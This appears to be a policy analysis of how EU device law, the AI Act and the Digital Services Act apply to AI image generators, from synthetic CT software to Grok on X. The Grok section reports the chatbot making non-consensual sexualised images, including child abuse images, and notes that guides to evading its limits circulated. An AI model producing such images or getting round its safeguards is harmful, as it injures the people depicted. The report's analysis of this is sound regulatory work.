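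Errors in a synthetic CT matter more for proton beams, because the tissue in front of the tumour determines how deep the protons travel. *Generating synthetic computed tomography for radiotherapy* (Rogowski, Terpstra and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition with 890 pairs of MRI and CT scans and 12 valid entries. With the best methods, the doses calculated on the synthetic and the real CT agreed, within a tolerance of 2 per cent and 2 millimetres, at more than 98 per cent of points for ordinary photon beams but only about 85 per cent for protons. Errors clustered at the edges of bone and air.

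The competition also showed that image similarity was only moderately related to dose accuracy, so a synthetic CT can closely resemble the real one and still give a wrong dose. An auditor would therefore need to test the accuracy of the dose rather than how realistic the images look.

### Two similar products in different classes

The French company TheraPanacea sells ART-Plan, a radiotherapy program with a module that generates a synthetic CT from an MRI scan. TheraPanacea's *Our products* lists ART-Plan as class IIb. MVision AI (2025) announced that its Workspace+ platform, which also generates synthetic CTs, had received a CE mark as a class IIa device.

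ART-Plan's class IIb classification probably follows from Rule 9, which puts devices that emit ionising radiation for treatment in class IIb, along with any device that controls them or directly influences their performance. The MDCG counts planning software that calculates a patient's dose as influencing the radiation source. ART-Plan calculates doses as well as generating images, and when several rules apply to a device, the strictest one determines its class.

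If a program only generates the synthetic CT and leaves the calculation to other software, Rule 9 applies less clearly. Rule 11 then requires at least class IIa, but a badly wrong dose could cause the serious deterioration in health that puts software in class IIb. Class IIb therefore seems right for both products. Workspace+ also has a module that predicts doses, which makes its lower class a little harder to explain. MVision AI's *Image+* stresses that clinicians review every synthetic CT before use, but such review does not lower a product's class under Rule 11.

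In practice the difference is modest, since a notified body audits the company and samples its product files in both classes.

### What the validation studies found

Researchers can test a synthetic CT by calculating the same treatment plan on it and on a real CT of the same patient. Nella and colleagues did this with Siemens software at University Hospital Zurich. Cusumano, Maspero and colleagues compared four products licensed for clinical use, including ones from Siemens and TheraPanacea, in *Standardizing MRI-only radiotherapy commissioning*.

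| Study | Patients | Accuracy of the dose | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaban and colleagues, 2026 | 31 (35 cases in the results) | All differences below 2% in 17 of 20 pelvic and 9 of 15 abdominal cases | No image at all for one patient; missing ribs |
| Nella and colleagues, 2025 | 60, of whom 30 had their treatment planned on a synthetic CT | Average dose to the target mostly within about 1% of the real CT | A difference of 3 to 4% for a target in the nasal sinuses |
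| Cusumano and colleagues, 2026 | 32 | 37 of 43 pelvic and 30 of 39 brain plans met the acceptance limits | 15 of 82 plans outside the limits |

The summary of the study by Gaban and colleagues makes the results look better than the table does. It reports agreement within 2 per cent in "98.8% of pelvic cases and 93.3% of abdominal cases", but these are shares of individual dose comparisons, and each patient had many. Counting by patient is more useful, because a wrong dose to one organ may be enough to cause harm. Some deviations were trivial, such as 4.8 per cent of a tiny dose to the rectum, but the differences of up to 6 per cent in doses to abdominal targets were not. All of those above 3 per cent came from two patients with liver tumours near the lungs, where breathing disturbs the MRI scan. The abdominal model was still a prototype, so its results don't describe a product on sale.

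The Zurich study is useful mainly for its description of the hospital's precautions. Siemens limited its software to the pelvis and brain and to patients in a suitable position. The hospital also excluded, among others, patients with open skulls, hip implants or tumours only in bone, and patients so large that the MRI scan is distorted near the tumour. It recalculates every plan as if the patient's whole body were water. If the average dose to the target then differs from the plan by more than the hospital's limits, the hospital can use a real CT instead. This check is crude and would probably miss an absent rib, but it takes little work and can expose large errors.

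A CE mark therefore didn't establish that the software was safe for every patient within its stated purpose. The notified body can't test each hospital's scanner or foresee every unusual patient, so part of the audit has to take place where staff use the product. *Challenges and opportunities in the development and clinical implementation of artificial intelligence* (2024), a position paper by radiotherapy experts, said that hospitals had no agreed way to do this. Cusumano and colleagues have since proposed common tolerances. They derived these tolerances only from the plans that passed, so the figures don't show the products' normal performance.

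### Cleaner MRI scans for diagnosis

MRI scans are slow, and a faster scan usually produces a noisier or less detailed image. AI software can clean up the result. AuntMinnie's *Subtle Medical secures CE Mark for SubtleHD* describes a program that denoises and sharpens scans of any part of the body. Subtle Medical says the program lets hospitals examine more patients and improves diagnostic confidence.

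Such a program would be at least Class IIa, both because of Rule 11 and because the MDCG puts MRI scanners themselves in that class.

Lost detail matters more in these images than in a synthetic CT. Gaban and colleagues explain that synthetic CTs look smooth because the network's output resembles an average of its training data, so small calcifications and pockets of gas can vanish. This rarely affects a dose calculation, but a small calcification may be what a radiologist is looking for. TheraPanacea therefore warns users not to base a diagnosis on ART-Plan. This is a good argument for classifying such software by purpose, since the same defect can be harmless in one use and dangerous in another.

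A denoising program has a similar problem, because random noise and a faint lesion can look alike. If the program removes too much, the lesion disappears with the noise, and if it sharpens too much, it may make noise look like a lesion.

An average score for image quality would hardly change if one lesion were lost. A better test would be to scan the same patients slowly and quickly, have radiologists read both versions without knowing which is which, and count the findings that appear in only one. The test would be much larger for a program intended for the whole body, because it would need enough patients with each important disease.

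### Why device law can handle these products

A clinician could also give an MRI scan to a general image model and ask it to produce a CT image or a sharper version of the scan. The table compares this with using a dedicated product.

| | Synthetic CT product | General image model |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Dose calculation in radiotherapy | Almost any picture, with no medical claim |
| Input | Certain types of MRI scan of certain body parts | Any picture, including a screenshot of a scan |
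| Measure of error | Difference in HU and dose from a real CT | None agreed for this use |
| Reader | Trained radiotherapy staff | Anyone with an account |
| Where the picture goes | Into the planning software | Wherever the user sends it |
| Serious incidents | The maker must report them to the authorities | The developer has no such duty under device law |

MRI Planner, from the Swedish company Spectronic Medical, shows how specific the first three rows can be. AccessGUDID's *MRI Planner*, an entry in the US device database, describes software that analyses a dedicated MRI image and generates a synthetic CT for treatment planning. According to Innolitics' *K211841* (2022), a summary of the product's US filing, one acceptance limit required that in 99 per cent of cases no region differ from the real CT by more than 1 gray (the unit of radiation dose) or 5 per cent of the dose. An auditor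 can check a limit like that without judging whether an image looks right.

The workflow is not fully closed, because users can export ART-Plan's synthetic CTs to other programs. ART-Plan marks these images as "Derived" and "Pseudo-CT" in the file's metadata, and TheraPanacea asks users not to confuse them with originals. A screenshot loses this metadata, although a radiotherapy department has little reason to share such images.

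The maker of a device can act on serious incidents as well as report them. TheraPanacea's instructions require a hospital to deactivate ART-Plan at the company's request and keep it off until the company has resolved the problem. If a general model distorted a scan, a hospital could complain to the developer, but device law would not require anyone to warn other hospitals.

Reporting works best for obvious failures. If a tumour receives 3 per cent too little radiation and grows back two years later, hardly anyone will connect this with a piece of bone missing from the synthetic CT. Hospitals would find small, repeated errors sooner by comparing a sample of synthetic CTs with real ones, especially after a software update.

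### Clinicians who use a general model

A general image model is unlikely to replace a synthetic CT product, even if its images look convincing. An ordinary picture file usually has 256 shades of grey, whereas Rogowski and colleagues compared CT values over a range from −1,024 to 3,000. Planning software also needs a complete set of slices aligned exactly with the patient.

The risk is greater in tasks where a clinician judges the result only by eye, such as sharpening a grainy scan. The model may add a plausible edge or remove a faint shadow. Because device law excludes general-purpose software, no notified body will have tested the model for this use.

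A program that draws a knee for a patient leaflet would stay outside device law, even if its maker advertised it to hospitals. Under the MDCG's software guidance, a medical device has to do something for the benefit of individual patients, and general material such as a medical atlas doesn't count. A wrong drawing could still hurt someone, for instance by showing an injection in the wrong place. But a nurse can check the drawing against known anatomy, and there is no such reference for whether a small spot really exists in one patient's liver.

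Whether an image generator counts as a medical device is less clear when a surgeon uses it to alter a patient's scan to show what an operation will achieve. The image is about an individual patient, but the generator still isn't a device unless its maker intended it for a medical purpose.

The MDCG's guidance covers companies that add a medical function to an ordinary product, such as dementia detection for a voice recording system. If the medical part depends on the user interface of a non-medical platform, the medical part's maker has to assess that interface too. By the same logic, a start-up that sells scan sharpening based on a general image model would have to show that the whole product is safe. It might struggle to keep doing so if the model's developer changed the model every few months.

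Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the US Food and Drug Administration, wants a separate system for AI models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, he thinks the law should neither treat these models as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated. Three experts who spoke to RAPS supported the plan. The plan doesn't cover general image models, but part of the reasoning applies to them, because a hospital knows what its staff use a model for and can test it on its own patients. It knows much less about a model from an outside developer, though, and the next update may make its test results out of date.

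The argument for applying device law to general models is that a distorted scan poses the same risk to a patient whatever the developer wrote in its terms of use. The main objection is that one doctor uploading a scan shouldn't turn a general product into a medical device.

This objection is convincing for occasional use, but much less so once a developer knows that clinicians regularly upload scans. The developer should then have to either declare the purpose and accept the device class that follows, or take reasonable steps to block such requests. Hospitals shouldn't wait for that, and could forbid staff to alter patients' scans with a general model unless the hospital has tested that version, much as Zurich tested its synthetic CTs. For leaflets, it should be enough for someone with medical training to check each picture.

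## How the EU AI Act sorts image generators

If clinicians use a general image model to sharpen scans, the model's developer has no duties under device law as long as the developer makes no medical claim. The developer may still have duties under the EU's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. The Act sorts finished products mainly by purpose, as device law does. It also has rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. Those rules apply regardless of what the model is used for.

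The Act distinguishes AI models from AI systems. A system is a finished product, such as a website that makes pictures from users' descriptions, and it may run on another company's model. The company that places a model or a system on the market is its provider. A deployer is a company or authority that uses a system professionally, so a teenager who makes pictures for fun is neither a provider nor a deployer.

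### What the Act took from device law

The EU AI Act places its strictest duties, short of a ban, on high-risk AI systems. A system can qualify as high-risk under Article 6 either because it is a product, or the safety component of a product, that needs an outside conformity assessment under a law listed in Annex I, or because its purpose is among the uses listed in Annex III.

The MDR and the IVDR are both listed in Annex I, so synthetic CT software, which needs review by a notified body, is high-risk. A medical image generator in class I would not be high-risk. If the reform of Rule 11 moved some software down to class I, its makers would avoid both that review and the AI Act's high-risk duties.

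Those duties include managing risks, checking training data quality, keeping technical documentation and designing the system so that people can oversee it. Before selling the system, the provider completes a conformity assessment, signs a declaration and adds the CE mark, as a device maker does.

The Act's definition of intended purpose relies on the provider's own statements, as the MDR's does. The definition, quoted in full in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), includes "the specific context and conditions of use", so the deployment setting is part of the purpose if the provider describes it.

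The draft guidelines, which the Commission published for comment in May 2026, differ from device law in how they treat products with many uses. The MDR doesn't cover a product whose maker never mentions medical use, but under the draft, a product could be high-risk even if its maker never mentions police use. If a provider presents its system as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's purpose, especially if they are feasible and foreseeable. Forbidding a use in the terms of service wouldn't help if the advertising promoted it.

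This handles a provider's silence better than device law does, but a court may not uphold it, because the definition refers to what the provider has specified and non-binding guidelines can't change that. The draft also does little for hospitals, because medical products become high-risk through device law, which excludes general-purpose software.

A system stays on the Annex III list even if a person checks its output. The Commission treats human oversight as a requirement for every high-risk system, whereas COCIR wanted oversight to lower the class of medical software.

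### What Annex III reaches and what it leaves out

Annex III lists 25 uses in eight areas. The European Commission calls the list exhaustive, although it must review it every year and can add uses under certain conditions. Making or altering pictures is not on the list, so an image generator is high-risk under Annex III only if its purpose includes one of the 25 uses. The table applies the wording in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* to hypothetical products.

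| Area | Probably high-risk | Probably not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | Reconstructs a blurred face and looks for it in a database | Sharpens family photographs |
| Employment | Generates job advertisements and decides who sees them | Only illustrates the advertisements |
| Law enforcement | Enhances a crime-scene photograph and rates its reliability as evidence | Draws a suspect from a witness's description |
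| Migration and borders | Ages old photographs so that border guards can recognise people | Checks travel documents |
| Courts | Reconstructs an accident to help a judge establish the facts | Reconstructs it for a newspaper |
| Elections | Generates campaign pictures meant to change people's votes | Generates charts for a campaign's internal planning |

Biometrics is the clearest example. Under the Commission's draft, linked AI systems are assessed as one if they serve a high-risk purpose together, so a company couldn't keep the face-sharpening part out of the high-risk category by selling it as a separate module. The biometric area also covers uses outside policing. AI Act Service Desk's *Biometrics*, a Commission help page, includes software that searches media archives for public figures by their face or voice.

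The classification of the suspect drawing is less certain. The drawing doesn't identify anyone by itself, but if the company also offered to compare it with a database of faces, the combined service would probably be high-risk.

Courts and elections count as one area in the Act. The remaining three areas are critical infrastructure, education, and essential services such as credit and public benefits, and they have little to do with generated pictures.

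Most of Annex III concerns systems that assess people or help decide what happens to them. AI Act Service Desk's *Law Enforcement* justifies including police uses by citing the imbalance of power and the risk of surveillance or arrest. Image generators usually do harm by showing people doing things they never did or by convincing viewers that something happened when it didn't. Apart from its entry on elections, Annex III barely covers these harms. An app that lets anyone alter a stranger's photograph isn't high-risk, and neither is a generator used to fake a dent in a car for an insurance claim. The Act bans nudification apps and requires providers to mark generated images, but neither rule requires an outside audit before the product is sold.

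The entry on elections could cover more image generators than it seems to if the Commission's reading of broad purposes holds. Almost any general image generator can produce a picture meant to influence votes, so its provider would have to exclude this use in all its documents and advertising or accept the high-risk duties.

### Three uses out of 25

For most Annex III uses, the provider checks its own system, as in class I, although "high-risk" sounds like class III. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, confirms that outside assessors currently have a role only in the three biometric uses: remote identification, sorting people into categories by biometric data, and emotion recognition. For the other 22, the provider has much heavier duties than a class I device maker, but no notified body verifies that it has fulfilled them.

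Even a biometric provider can avoid the notified body if it fully applies harmonised standards, technical norms that count as evidence of compliance. Most of these standards don't exist yet. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

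Article 6(3) also lets providers exempt a listed system from the high-risk category if they judge that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does preparatory work. They can't exempt systems that profile people. A provider that uses the exemption must write down its reasons and register the system in an EU database. Device law creates no such record when a maker decides that its software isn't a device, so authorities are more likely to spot a mistake under the AI Act. But a provider that believes its generator isn't on the list at all doesn't have to register it.

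Under the 2026 amendments, if the same company or group provides both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, the Commission's AI Office supervises the system, with some exceptions. The Commission is then also responsible for any outside assessment before sale, so the company can't choose and pay its own auditor the way PIP did.

### Duties for the model, whatever its use

Unlike device law, the AI Act also places duties on the company that trained the underlying model. Under Article 53, the provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the authorities and give information to companies that build on the model. It must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. A provider that publishes its model under a free and open-source licence may be exempt from the first two duties. The exemption matters for image models because many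 companies adapt models that others have published.

These duties have applied since August 2025 and are the same whether the model is used in an advertising studio or a hospital. They mostly concern information. No notified body assesses the model, though the AI Office can demand documents and run its own evaluation.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set an indicative threshold of 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), or individual calculations, used in training. An earlier working paper had proposed 10²², a tenth of that figure, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison by the law firm Orrick. To count as general-purpose, a model must also be able to generate language, images from text or video from text, and the Commission's *General FAQ* makes clear that text-to-image models can qualify.

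A thousand chips, each performing 3 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, would reach 10²³ operations in about four days, which is within the means of a well-funded start-up.

The compute threshold is only an indication that a model is general-purpose, because such a model must also be able to do many distinct tasks. A large network that can only turn MRI scans into synthetic CTs would not qualify. Compute is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to whether a model's pictures will hurt anyone. A small company's generator might stay below the threshold even if millions of people used it.

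The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundred times as much, which would take the same thousand chips more than a year. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* notes that a model can also fall into this group under other criteria, such as its number of users. Under Articles 52 and 55, the provider must notify the Commission, test the model (including with deliberate attacks), and reduce the systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

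A model that only makes pictures probably needs much less compute than the threshold. An image generator is more likely to pass it as part of a large model that also writes text and code, because of that model's overall size. The EU's code of practice names four risks that providers of models above the threshold must always examine: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over the model, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A fake political image might count as manipulation, but a humiliating picture of a private person fits none of the four well.

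### When an ordinary image editor becomes a police tool

Under Article 25, a distributor, importer, deployer or other company takes on the provider's duties if it gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose, puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies a high-risk system (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 25*).

Suppose a developer sells a general image editor, based on its own model, for posters and holiday photographs. A start-up licenses the editor and trains it further on footage from security cameras. It then connects the editor to a face-search program and sells the package to police forces for identifying suspects. The duties fall as follows:

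1. The start-up becomes the provider of a high-risk biometric system. It must test and document the whole package, and it needs a notified body unless it can rely on complete standards.
2. The developer stops being the provider of that particular system. It must still give the start-up technical documentation, tell it about known weaknesses and allow it to test the editor.
3. The developer keeps its duties for the underlying model. The start-up would become a model provider only if its extra training used more than a third of the original compute, a test that Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) describes. If the original training took 6 × 10²³ FLOP and the start-up added 10²¹, it used one six-hundredth.
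4. The police force is the deployer. It must follow the instructions and assign trained people to oversee the system.

The developer's help could be essential, because when the editor sharpens a face it may add an eyebrow or a scar that the person doesn't have, and the developer may be the only one who knows how often this happens. But the developer has no duty to help if it has clearly stated that nobody may turn its editor into a high-risk system. Under the Commission's draft, the same exclusion, if consistent, also keeps the editor itself out of the high-risk category. A developer therefore has little reason to leave out the exclusion unless it wants police customers.

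The start-up may also be able to get the information through Article 25(4), which requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components, including suppliers of general-purpose models, even under an open licence. The 2026 amendments added fines for breaking either duty. But a developer that refuses to do business with the start-up has no agreement to break. The start-up would then have to find another editor, which is probably better than selling the police a tool whose weaknesses it can't assess.

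The case is harder if a detective sharpens a suspect's face in an ordinary image editor and puts the result into a search program the force already owns. Article 25 covers deployers, so the police force could become the provider of a high-risk system. But the AI Act defines purpose by what the provider states, and it isn't clear whether a user can "modify" that purpose just by ignoring it. Device law would not normally treat a doctor who sharpens a scan with a general model as the model's manufacturer. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which could sensibly make the force responsible once it tells officers to work this way or knows that they regularly do.

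### Later deadlines, and medical devices

The 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk duties because the standards and many of the national authorities weren't ready:

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under Annex I, including medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market by the new dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, and providers can keep selling new copies. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A company could therefore sell its July 2028 version of a synthetic CT program to private clinics for years. The company would have a reason to postpone improvements, because a significant redesign would end the exemption.

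Legislators kept medical devices in Section A of Annex I, so the AI Act's high-risk requirements will apply to them directly, in addition to the medical device rules. They moved machinery from Section A to Section B, which put its AI requirements into the machinery law instead. For medical devices, the notified body will check the AI Act's requirements as part of the device assessment, so a maker won't need a second procedure.

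Under a new power to reduce duplication, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 which AI Act duties can be limited because a product law already protects people at least as well. The overall level of protection must not fall. The MDR already requires a risk management system, so that duty is an obvious candidate. The AI Act's rules on training data would be harder to drop, because the MDR has no comparably detailed rules and gaps in that data may explain errors such as the closed skulls in synthetic CTs.

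This compromise may not last. The European Commission's December 2025 proposal to reform device law would amend Annex I to move medical devices to Section B as well. RAPS's *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy* also describes calls at a Barcelona conference for simpler European rules on AI in health products. The complaint about duplicated paperwork is reasonable, but the new power can deal with much of it. Moving devices to Section B would leave patients waiting for future device legislation to set the AI requirements.

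### Is an AI system really a product?

Critics have doubted from the start that product-safety law suits AI. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards argued in *Regulating AI in Europe* (2022) that AI passes through many hands rather than being finished and sold by one maker, and that its effects depend on where and on whom people use it. She also objected that the draft Act gave no role to the people affected. Product law mostly concerns the maker and the user, and the person shown in a generated picture may be neither.

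Edwards was writing about the Commission's 2021 proposal. Parliament and the Council later added the chapter on general-purpose models, and the final Act also lets anyone complain to a market surveillance authority. These changes answer part of her criticism, but the difficulty with intended purpose remains. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, points out that repurposing a system can move it into a higher risk category. Intended purpose and risk are also harder to determine for general-purpose AI.

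*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) divides the chain into model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers, and allocates duties by principles that include control, foreseeability and benefit. By those principles, the exclusion in Article 25 looks too generous. The editor's developer controls how the editor was trained, can foresee that police officers will want to sharpen faces, and earns money from the licence. It should at least have to disclose known weaknesses to anyone who builds on the editor, whatever its terms forbid.

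Defenders of the risk-based design reply that the Act adds to product law instead of merely copying it. The European Parliament and Council argue in the 2026 amendments that the high-risk requirements address problems specific to AI, such as bias and unpredictable behaviour, and complement the older safety rules. According to the Commission's draft guidelines, a limited list of uses spares most AI systems unnecessary burdens. The amendments keep the risk-based approach, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026).

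There is also a practical argument for placing the heaviest duties, as Article 25 does, on the company that sells a face-search package. That company knows who will use the package and what a mistake could do, whereas the model developer can't test its model in every hospital and police station. The arrangement is sensible as long as the company gets the information it needs.

The argument is much weaker for a public image app. No later company gives the app a high-risk purpose, and the person who asks for a harmful picture may be a private user, who has no deployer duties under the Act. The app's provider is then the only company that can prevent the harm, but Annex III doesn't require it to have the app audited.

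## Grok on X: one image generator under platform rules

At the end of 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter photographs that strangers had posted of themselves. They replied to a photograph with a short request, and an altered copy appeared underneath, showing the person in a bikini, in underwear or naked. The AI Act required no outside audit of such a tool, but X had duties under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), whose strictest rules apply to the largest platforms.

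### What happened, and how often

Grok has been part of X since 2024 and could already make pictures there, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026). In late December 2025, X made this easier by letting users edit any picture on the site with a typed request. Grok usually posted the result as a public reply, where the pictured person's friends and colleagues could see it. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* stresses that users worked from ordinary photos posted online. The person shown might not have an X account.

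Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that Grok's users generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The number comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which estimated it from a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok made on X over eleven days. "At least" is therefore too strong. An estimate of 23,000 corresponds to about a hundred images in the sample, so chance alone could put the true total anywhere between roughly 19,000 and 28,000. The age of a person in a generated image is also hard to judge. Even 19,000 would mean more than 1,700 such images a day.

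The centre also estimated that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised pictures of people of all ages. That figure includes pictures of people in swimwear and doesn't indicate how many of the people shown had consented.

Researchers could make these estimates only because Grok posted in public. They can't sample a private app's output, so a lack of estimates for such an app is not evidence that it is safe.

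xAI began by restricting who could use the tool. On 9 January 2026, it limited picture requests to Grok on X to paying subscribers, but the stand-alone app and website stayed open to everyone else. On 14 January, X announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people there to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, called X's measures a "welcome development" the next day but continued its investigation, as CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* recounts.

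The restrictions did not work reliably. Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised pictures when users said that the person had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). In June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok.com. Clubic's summary of the investigation, *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026), adds that guides to evading the limits were circulating openly. The findings show that xAI had not removed all such pictures from its own site by June, but they don't prove that the website's filters were weaker than X's, because some of the pictures may date from before January.

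### What a very large platform must do

The DSA's strictest rules apply to platforms with an average of at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the Commission has designated them as very large. X is one of them. Four duties matter here:

1. Under Article 34, X must assess the risks of its service at least once a year, and also before it launches a function likely to have a critical impact on them. The risks include illegal content, gender-based violence and serious harm to mental well-being.
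2. Under Article 35, it must reduce those risks, for example by redesigning a function.
3. Under Article 37, it must pay for an independent audit of its compliance at least once a year. If the auditor's opinion isn't fully positive, X has a month to set out what it will change, or to justify leaving things as they are.
4. Under Article 42, it must send the risk and audit reports to the authorities and publish them.

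The risks in Article 34 of the Digital Services Act aren't limited to a platform's own users, so X has to consider harm to a woman who has never opened the site. This suits image generators better than the MDR's definition of a serious incident, which wouldn't cover the humiliation a generated image could cause her.

X chooses its auditor, as a device maker chooses its notified body. The auditor may not have sold related services to X in the previous 12 months, charge a fee that depends on the result, or audit X for more than ten years in a row. These rules are sensible, but the audit comes late. Unlike the maker of a class III device, X can launch a risky function without anyone's permission, as long as it has assessed the function first. The auditor might not examine the function until many months later, whereas Grok made those 4.6 million pictures in eleven days.

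X may never have written a risk assessment of Grok. Vergnolle read X's three yearly risk reports and found that none of them mentioned the chatbot. The first report was due in 2023, before X had built Grok into the site, but that doesn't excuse the omission from the later two. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item".

An audit should catch an omission like this, because Article 37 covers compliance with Article 34. But an auditor who only checks how well a company manages the risks it listed will miss any it left out. TÜV Rheinland had a similar problem at PIP, where the documents described the approved gel. A DSA auditor should therefore start by opening an ordinary account and listing the site's functions, which would take an afternoon.

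### Two investigations without a result

The European Commission opened its Grok case on 26 January 2026. According to its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), it is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks of Grok's functions, and whether X submitted a special risk report before deploying them. PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks* lists the provisions at stake as Articles 34(1) and (2), 35(1) and 42(2). Article 37 isn't among them, so the case may reveal little about what X's auditors did.

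The case was still undecided on 3 December 2026, when Vergnolle's article appeared. That day, the Commission announced a preliminary finding against Meta over scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, 31 months after opening those proceedings in April 2024. At that pace, a preliminary finding on Grok would come around August 2028.

The Meta case should still worry X. One of the main criticisms in the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) is that Meta's risk assessment identified scam advertisements as a risk but did not properly analyse how the scammers worked, for instance by using AI-generated pictures of public figures. X's yearly reports didn't identify Grok as a risk at all. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine a platform up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

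Ofcom has been investigating X under the British Online Safety Act since 12 January 2026. Among other things, it is examining whether X updated its risk assessment before making significant changes, according to SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026), so British law has a duty much like the one in Article 34. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the regulator narrowed the case to illegal content on 14 October and had not yet issued a provisional finding. It set aside the child-safety part after X closed a gap that had let some unverified accounts see pornography. That gap was not directly related to the reports about Grok.

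Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to make internet providers block a site. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of intimate deepfakes.

Investigations can influence a company before they conclude. X restricted Grok about three weeks after the outcry began, when Ofcom was already asking questions. Clubic reports that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, put Grok's legal risks at more than €460 million in a stock market filing. But xAI was also facing bad publicity, so it's hard to tell how much of the change was due to regulators.

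### Three ways to reach the same model

People can use Grok on X or through xAI's own app and website. xAI also sells access through a developer interface, which lets another company's software send requests to the model and receive pictures. The duties depend on the route:

| Route | DSA duties for very large platforms | British Online Safety Act | EU nudification ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok on X | Yes, for X | Yes, for X | Yes |
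| Grok's own app and website | Only if they count as part of X or a related system, or if the Commission designates them separately | Depends on their functions | Yes |
| Developer interface | Not for the interface itself; a customer that is a very large platform has its own duties | Depends on the customer's product | Yes for the customer's product; less clear for xAI |

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models come on top of these and don't change with the route.

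Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that the British law covers a service if its users can interact, if it has a search function or if it produces pornographic material. Many chatbots fall partly or entirely outside these criteria. In January, Ofcom was considering xAI's compliance separately from X's.

Vergnolle says Grok comes in three variants and argues that it is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have assessed it. Her argument is convincing for the version inside X. For the stand-alone app, it depends on how closely the app and X are connected, which the Commission could settle in its decision. The argument is hard to extend to a photo editor from an unrelated company that only pays to use the model.

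The size threshold leaves out many other services. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites known for sexual deepfakes, leaked celebrity pictures and similar material for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, including 46 women, about one in six of the women in Parliament. This count includes people whose names appeared in search results for pages that may never have held a picture. Eight members, all women, had manipulated sexual images of them online at the time.

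Shultz and colleagues conclude that most of the harm occurs on small, often offshore sites, which the strictest DSA duties don't reach. Their search covered only sites already known for such material, so it can't establish what share of the harm occurs on small sites. But it does show that a rule only for very large platforms would leave many victims without help.

### The ban on nudification systems

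EU law used to treat these pictures mainly as a matter of content, privacy and transparency, as Euronews (2026) explains. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has also banned certain systems that make them. The ban covers realistic pictures, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activities, made without that person's explicit consent. It also covers child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent.

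Jarovsky (2026) quotes the ban's conditions in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. A provider may not put a system on the market if it is intended to make the banned material. The same applies to a system that lacks adequate safeguards if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can get without significant technical modification. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material.

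The second condition for providers goes further than medical device law, because providers cannot defend themselves by staying silent about a use of their product that everyone can see.

Grok would probably have broken the ban if it had applied in early January 2026. Users could get the pictures with a one-sentence request, without modifying anything. The outcome was plainly reproducible, and xAI could hardly have called it unforeseeable after the first few days. But many of the pictures would have fallen outside the ban, because the European Parliament and Council exclude realistic pictures of partly nude people if no intimate parts are visible. A fake picture of a colleague in a bikini, for example, is generally not banned. The block that X announced on 14 January covered bikinis, so it was stricter on this point than the new law.

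A ban needs a clear boundary because companies must know what they may sell, so some humiliating pictures will always fall just outside it. X's duty to reduce risks has no such boundary, so the Commission could treat a large number of bikini pictures as gender-based violence even if the ban covers none of them.

The ban applies in every deployment setting, but the setting affects which safeguards a provider needs. The European Parliament and Council want the safeguards to be reasonable for the particular system and the way the provider distributes it. A company that runs a website can watch for misuse and respond. A company that publishes a model for download has much less control afterwards, so it can't be expected to do the same. This distinction is realistic, but people who want such pictures may switch to downloadable models. Shultz and colleagues want the rules to cover the misuse of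 these models too.

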